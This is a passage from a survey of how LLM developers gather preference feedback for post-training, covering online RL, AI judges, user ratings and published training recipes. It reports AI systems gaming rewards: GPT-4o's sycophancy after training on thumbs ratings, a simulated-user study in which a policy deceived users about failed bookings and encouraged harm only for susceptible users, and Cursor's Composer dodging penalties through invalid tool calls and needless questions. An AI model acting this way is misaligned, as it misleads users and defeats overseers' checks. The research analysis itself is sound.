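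The two selection rules favour nearly opposite kinds of pairs, which may explain the different results. Asghari and colleagues query pairs on which their 100 small networks disagree, while Oh and colleagues query those the policy already separates most clearly, where the verdict is often predictable. Asghari and colleagues also train a reward model on the verdicts, which can apply what it learns from one comparison to many other answers. When they tried online training without a reward model, it was not competitive. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so their result doesn't rule out better rules.

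### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A developer can also let an AI label everything and have people correct it where it is most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in a loop:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
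4. Where the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the method flips the label without asking anyone.
5. People label a batch of the remaining pairs with low agreement.
6. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each counted several times, and from the AI labels that look reliable. The loop then returns to step 3.

The last reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO. People had labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's preference data and 7% of those in a dataset of summaries. At a minute per pair, labelling 6% of 10,000 pairs takes ten hours, instead of 167 for all of them. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the finished policy's answers to the starting model's.

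| Labels used for DPO | Anthropic's preference data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Xu and colleagues' method, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The choice of pairs clearly mattered here. Reviewers can look specifically for wrong AI labels, whereas most random checks go to labels that were already right. Xu and colleagues say their method did better than purely human labels because it filters out some of the noise in those labels.

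The saving may be smaller with ordinary raters, because the human labels used as the reference were probably unusually consistent. The reward model agreed with those labels on 89.6% of test pairs from Anthropic's data, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The method is also poor at finding systematic errors, because it looks for labels that conflict with the general pattern of the AI's choices. If the AI judge consistently prefers long answers, the reward model learns that preference too, and the wrong labels are ranked among those on which the two agree. People check fewer than 0.1% of all pairs from that end of the ranking. A random sample across the whole dataset costs more per error found, but it can reveal a bias that the AI judge and the reward model share.

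### Starting online learning from old data

A learner can need fewer live comparisons if it starts from existing ones. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* develops warmPref-PS, an algorithm that uses old preferences to form a probability distribution over possible reward functions, giving more weight to raters who seem more competent. At each step it draws one reward function from the distribution, takes the action that would be best under it, and updates the distribution based on the result. The draws vary early on, so the algorithm tries different actions. As evidence accumulates, the draws vary less and the algorithm settles on good actions.

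The old data substantially reduced regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. But the thesis studies a linear bandit, a simple problem in which the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, so its result gives little indication of how many verdicts old data would save in training a language model. Sun and colleagues' finding that Zephyr benefited from starting with a static round is closer to practice.

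### Reactions from users

Users of a deployed product can judge the current model's answers for free, but most don't, and those who do may be rewarding something other than quality.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on heart reactions, which users of Meta's chatbot attached to only about 0.1% of messages. The training set had a million messages, 10% of them with hearts. If none of the messages with hearts were repeated, collecting those 100,000 took around 100 million messages, which only a very large product can supply.

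The reward model's average score predicted the rate of hearts in live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten chatbot versions that had not trained on it. The researchers then used the model as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. Giving it a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% in a live test, and a weight of 0.3 raised the rate by 28%.

Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals because users seldom put a heart on any refusal. Users often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, so the policy could raise its reward by ending answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

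OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

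The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and the company has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

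The checks before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the model had just trained on, so a policy that had learned to win ratings would do well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI now calls its decision to release it anyway "the wrong call".

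### When only a few users reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in rounds, each time on conversations with the latest policy. They used KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings and doesn't need paired responses. Another language model played the users, who talked about personal problems, asked for advice or political opinions, or wanted to book a trip.

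Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The policy encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly. When the booking tool failed, the policy told users that the booking had succeeded.

In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while still giving the others sensible advice. Sound feedback from the other 98% could not prevent this, because a policy can give different answers to different prompts. An average over all users would barely show the problem, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

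The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75% of the training data, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed the tasks so that bad behaviour would be rewarded, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users would teach a model the same behaviour.

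### Live training on accepted code

Programming tools have a better signal, because users act on the output. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the user's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains it on whether users accept the suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

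$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further edits elsewhere in the code.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so user feedback is plentiful. But the company wants feedback on the current policy, and releasing a new version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At that rate, 300 updates would take 19 to 25 days. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1%, and the benefit was almost entirely fewer unwanted interruptions.

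Acceptance is still an imperfect measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for its coding assistant, Copilot, but that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters users keep.

In March 2026, Cursor extended live training to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects user responses, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version if it passes. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

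Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. At first the company discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company noticed this when the rate of edits fell, and changed the reward to fix it.

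Jackson and colleagues argue that a model will find it harder to get away with cheating in live use than in a simulation, because real users who want to get something done will notice, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't. It is less plausible when users like the flawed answer, as many did with GPT-4o, or can't see the flaw. For example, the simulated users who gave good ratings to failed bookings had no way of knowing that the bookings had failed.

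## How published training recipes assign their sources

Cursor trains its models for one kind of work and gets its feedback from that work. Developers of general-purpose models have to combine several feedback sources, and some describe in technical reports which source they used at each stage. The most detailed reports come from developers that release their models' weights.

### From rounds of DPO to live checkers

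According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's early chat models learned only by rejection sampling. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the policy learned to imitate it. Meta later added a PPO stage, which queried the reward model live.

For its next generation of models, Meta replaced the live stage with rounds of DPO, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta collected new preferences on answers from the best models of earlier rounds. A reward model again picked answers for fine-tuning. Meta then used DPO to train the policy, mainly on the newest preferences because they best matched its current answers. Meta also adjusted the training to stop preferred answers from losing probability, a weakness of DPO described earlier.

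*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used an AI judge to label fixed data and programs to check answers live during training. For most prompts, four models wrote answers and GPT-4o rated each one from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Ai2 used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302, with one pass through the data for each. It then trained both models with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, using programs to check the final answers to maths problems and whether answers obeyed precise instructions. Ai2 named this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

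The live stage raised average scores only slightly, from 64.4 to 64.8 for the smaller model and from 75.9 to 76.0 for the larger one. The smaller model gained most on the tasks that the programs checked, such as 3.3 points on GSM8K, but lost 1.7 points on safety. When Ai2 weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even with a dependable checker, because the checker covers only part of what the model has to do.

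*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) relies much more on live training. Its first version, R1-Zero, used no labelled examples after pretraining. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, using rules that rewarded correct answers in the right format. DeepSeek left out neural reward models because it found that they "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. It also abandoned process reward models, which score each step of a solution. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which includes a case study of the project, DeepSeek did so because steps are hard to define and to judge, and because a model that scores them will be exploited and need retraining.

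R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages:

1. R1 learned from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It trained live on rule-based rewards.
3. DeepSeek sampled answers from the result, selected the good ones and fine-tuned the model on them together with other data.
4. A second live stage aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless.

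According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in its third training stage and introduced learned preference rewards only in the fourth. This kept learned rewards, the more exploitable source, out of the main reasoning stage.

### Olmo 3 adds a live judge

*Olmo 3* (2025), also from Ai2, keeps Tülu 3's order of fine-tuning, DPO and live training, but changes the sources. The DPO data for its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, uses model size as the label, and no one judged the pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one.

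Training a development model on these pairs with DPO raised its average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while training it to imitate only the preferred answers lowered the score to 64.5.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, Ai2 also used pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The table shows the average score after DPO on different sets of pairs.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 |
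| Pairs from the older OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Pairs with newer models as writers and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, also rejecting the lowest-rated answer | 57.4 |
| Pairs labelled by model size only | 57.6 |
| Pairs labelled by model size and pairs labelled by the judge | 60.4 |

A stronger judge and better answers did not improve results by themselves, probably because the answers had become too similar in quality. Larger differences between the answers did help. Both kinds of label also favoured longer answers. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer, so Ai2 limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in conversational data.

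In the live stage, programs check mathematics, code and whether answers follow precise instructions. Qwen3 32B scores conversational answers from 0 to 1, comparing them with a reference answer if there is one. Conversational prompts made up about a fifth of the total for Olmo 3 Think and 29% for Olmo 3 Instruct.

The judge, though fallible, seems to have limited the harm from training against a dependable checker. When Ai2 trained a model only on precise instructions, the model followed them better but scored lower on AlpacaEval. Training on the full mixture kept both scores high, which Ai2 attributes to the judge's reward for well-formed answers. Policies trained on a single kind of task also earned higher training rewards than policies trained on the mixture, but they did no better on benchmarks.

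The protection was incomplete in a longer run. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think 32B with live feedback for 750 steps and later continued to 2,300 for Olmo 3.1. Over the extra steps, its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. But its AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 at step 750 and 69.1 at step 2,300, the same as before DPO.

Ai2 also tested what each stage contributes, using the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1,000 live steps.

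| Stages after fine-tuning | Average | IFEval (instructions) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 |
| Live training | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 |
| DPO, then live training | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 |

DPO alone raised the average score more than live training alone, and using both raised it most. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, so small differences may be chance. The test also leaves out the opposite order, with reinforcement learning before DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how training stages change models, lists that order in the recipe for another open model, Apertus 1.5 8B.

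### Live judges in the reports from 2026

In 2026, several developers reported querying AI judges live on tasks that programs can't check. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from NVIDIA, starts reinforcement learning with checkers on many kinds of task, then moves to software engineering. A final RLHF stage is meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of conversations.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (NVIDIA, 2026) uses a version of Qwen3-235B as a judge, which reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them. To get a cleaner signal, NVIDIA has the judge compare every pair of answers to a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for 16 answers. NVIDIA also adjusts the rewards for length and makes a bonus for brevity depend on the answer's quality.

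*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, uses programs to check logic, code and instruction following, and AI judges to check science and mathematics. In a 450-step test, scores averaged 2.0% higher with these judges than with Math-Verify, a rule-based checker. This fits the earlier finding that rule-based checkers reject many correct science answers.

For open-ended requests, StepFun's judge estimates the chance that an answer beats a fixed reference answer. In a 200-step test, an addition called MetaRM improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. For research reports, a judge marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

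Both tests may have been too short to reveal exploitation, which took longer to begin in some of Wang and colleagues' runs with biased rubric judges.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines rules, reward models and AI judges in its general reinforcement learning stage. It explains that rules are precise but can reward only what they can express. Z.ai also uses human experts' answers as examples of style and quality, because models trained only on model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic.

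*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the early recipes. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and programming. Rules or tests provide the reward where possible. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced the usual reward models, which output a single number, with the policy itself, which grades answers using a rubric. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to grade as well as to answer.

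DeepSeek says its method gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but it supports neither claim with a comparison. A comparison would be useful because, in Zhou's experiments, a self-judging policy came to accept nearly all its own answers. DeepSeek's method uses rubrics, human annotations and direct training of the judge, safeguards that Zhou's basic version lacked.

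DeepSeek then combines the experts into one model by on-policy distillation. The new model writes answers, and more than ten experts supply their own probabilities for every possible next token. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is one of the $N$ experts and $w_i$ is its weight. This stage replaced a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, because DeepSeek wanted to avoid the loss of ability that often comes with mixing rewards. The experts are a live source, but a hard one to exploit. With a single expert, the loss is lowest when the policy copies it exactly, so the policy gains nothing by finding answers that the expert overrates. It can still inherit any flaw that the expert learned from its own rewards.

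### Do checkers go live while judges label?

The table compares the recipes. The second column covers preferences and selected examples, but not every fine-tuning dataset.

| Model | Sources for fixed data | Sources queried live | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Preferences; a reward model selects answers to imitate | None at each step | Fine-tuning and DPO, in repeated rounds |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | Checkers | Fine-tuning, DPO, live training |
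| DeepSeek-R1 | Selection of the model's own answers | Rules, with learned rewards in the last stage | Fine-tuning and live training, twice |
| Olmo 3 | Model size; also GPT-4.1 for Instruct | Checkers and an AI judge | Fine-tuning, DPO, live training |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Preferences, used to train the judge | Checkers and an AI judge | Checkers before the judge |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Preferences, used to train the judge | Checkers and AI judges | Different source for each kind of task |
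| GLM-5 | Expert-written answers | Rules, reward models and AI judges | Sources combined in one stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | A small set of human annotations | Checkers, the policy as its own judge, then expert models | Separate experts, then distillation |

Tülu 3 and the main reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 fit the rule of querying dependable checkers live and using fallible judges to label data. Most of the later recipes also fit the first half of the rule, since they use programs live for many of the tasks that programs can check. The exception is StepFun's, which uses AI judges for science and mathematics.

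Checkers can also filter fixed data. Ai2 used them on Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples to remove wrong programs and answers that didn't follow instructions. Some checkers are less reliable than they look. For several of Olmo 3's programming datasets, a pipeline of language models wrote both the solutions and the tests. Ai2 kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and removed the tests it failed. The solution therefore passes all the remaining tests even if it is wrong, so those tests can be wrong in much the same way as the reference answers that Zhu and Kang studied.

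The second half of the rule no longer describes practice. Olmo 3 and all the 2026 recipes in the table query AI judges live. Most add safeguards such as reference answers, corrections for length or a mixture of other rewards, which suggests that their developers don't consider the judges safe on their own. The recipes use judges mainly for tasks that a program couldn't score, so the practical alternatives are to have the same judge label fixed data or to leave those tasks out of reinforcement learning.

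None of the ablations described here compares a live judge with the same judge used only to label fixed data. Olmo 3's stages differ in both their sources and their training methods, while StepFun's tests replace one live source with another. The spread of live judges therefore shows that developers find them useful, but not that they work better than the same judges used offline. A rising reward during training wouldn't show this either, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with weak rubric judges.

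### Choices based on tests and choices based on cost

Developers often chose a source by cost when tests showed little difference in quality. For Tülu 3, Ai2 had five AI judges label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored highest, but Ai2 says it chose GPT-4o for convenience, price and speed.

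Ai2 also compared DPO with PPO trained against a reward model. PPO scored slightly lower on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. Ai2 had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and says more work might have improved PPO. The test is therefore better evidence about machine time than about quality. Meta likewise says DPO needed less computation than PPO for its large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

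Live training takes a lot of compute even when the verdicts take little, because the policy has to generate so much text. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, 20 machines generated answers and eight trained the model, yet the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for answers. Ai2 reused the prompt mixture from its 7-billion-parameter model for the 32B model to save compute and time. NVIDIA gave software engineering its own stage in training Nemotron 3 Super because those answers take much longer to generate and would hold up the other tasks.

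Other choices have more direct support. In Tülu 3's live stage, adding a reward model's score to the checker's result made the results noisier, and using the checker alone worked better on GSM8K. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares training with live checkers to more training on fixed examples. NVIDIA started live training from a model trained for about three passes through its fine-tuning data, then compared the result with a model trained for about five passes. The live-trained model matched or beat the other in every area tested.

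DeepSeek's decision to keep neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training falls between the two groups. DeepSeek says it observed reward hacking, and the controlled experiments described earlier make that plausible. But it observed this in its own large runs, which don't show how a different reward model, or one refreshed between rounds, would have performed.

### What remains undisclosed

Even open recipes can be incomplete. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the training of OLMo 2. The researchers could match their DPO settings to a run that Ai2 had logged publicly, but the logged settings and code version for the live stage were not available. The names of Ai2's live runs include learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while its published commands use 5 × 10⁻⁷.

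Some developers now release more of the models involved in training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with a copy of the model from every major stage, including those before and after DPO. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released the judge it used for RLHF. With both a judge and the policy trained against it, outsiders could measure how much training exposed each of the judge's flaws.

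Closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough to fill in a row of the table for their current models. They don't release their preference data, judge prompts or reward models, and they don't report the number of live updates or most comparisons between alternatives. OpenAI didn't reveal that it had added users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward until the model's flattery had drawn attention, and it didn't say how much weight the ratings had.

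Benchmark scores can't show which recipe chose its feedback sources better. In *Tulu 3*, Ai2 says it can't rule out that closed models were trained on the test questions, so a high score may reflect that training instead.
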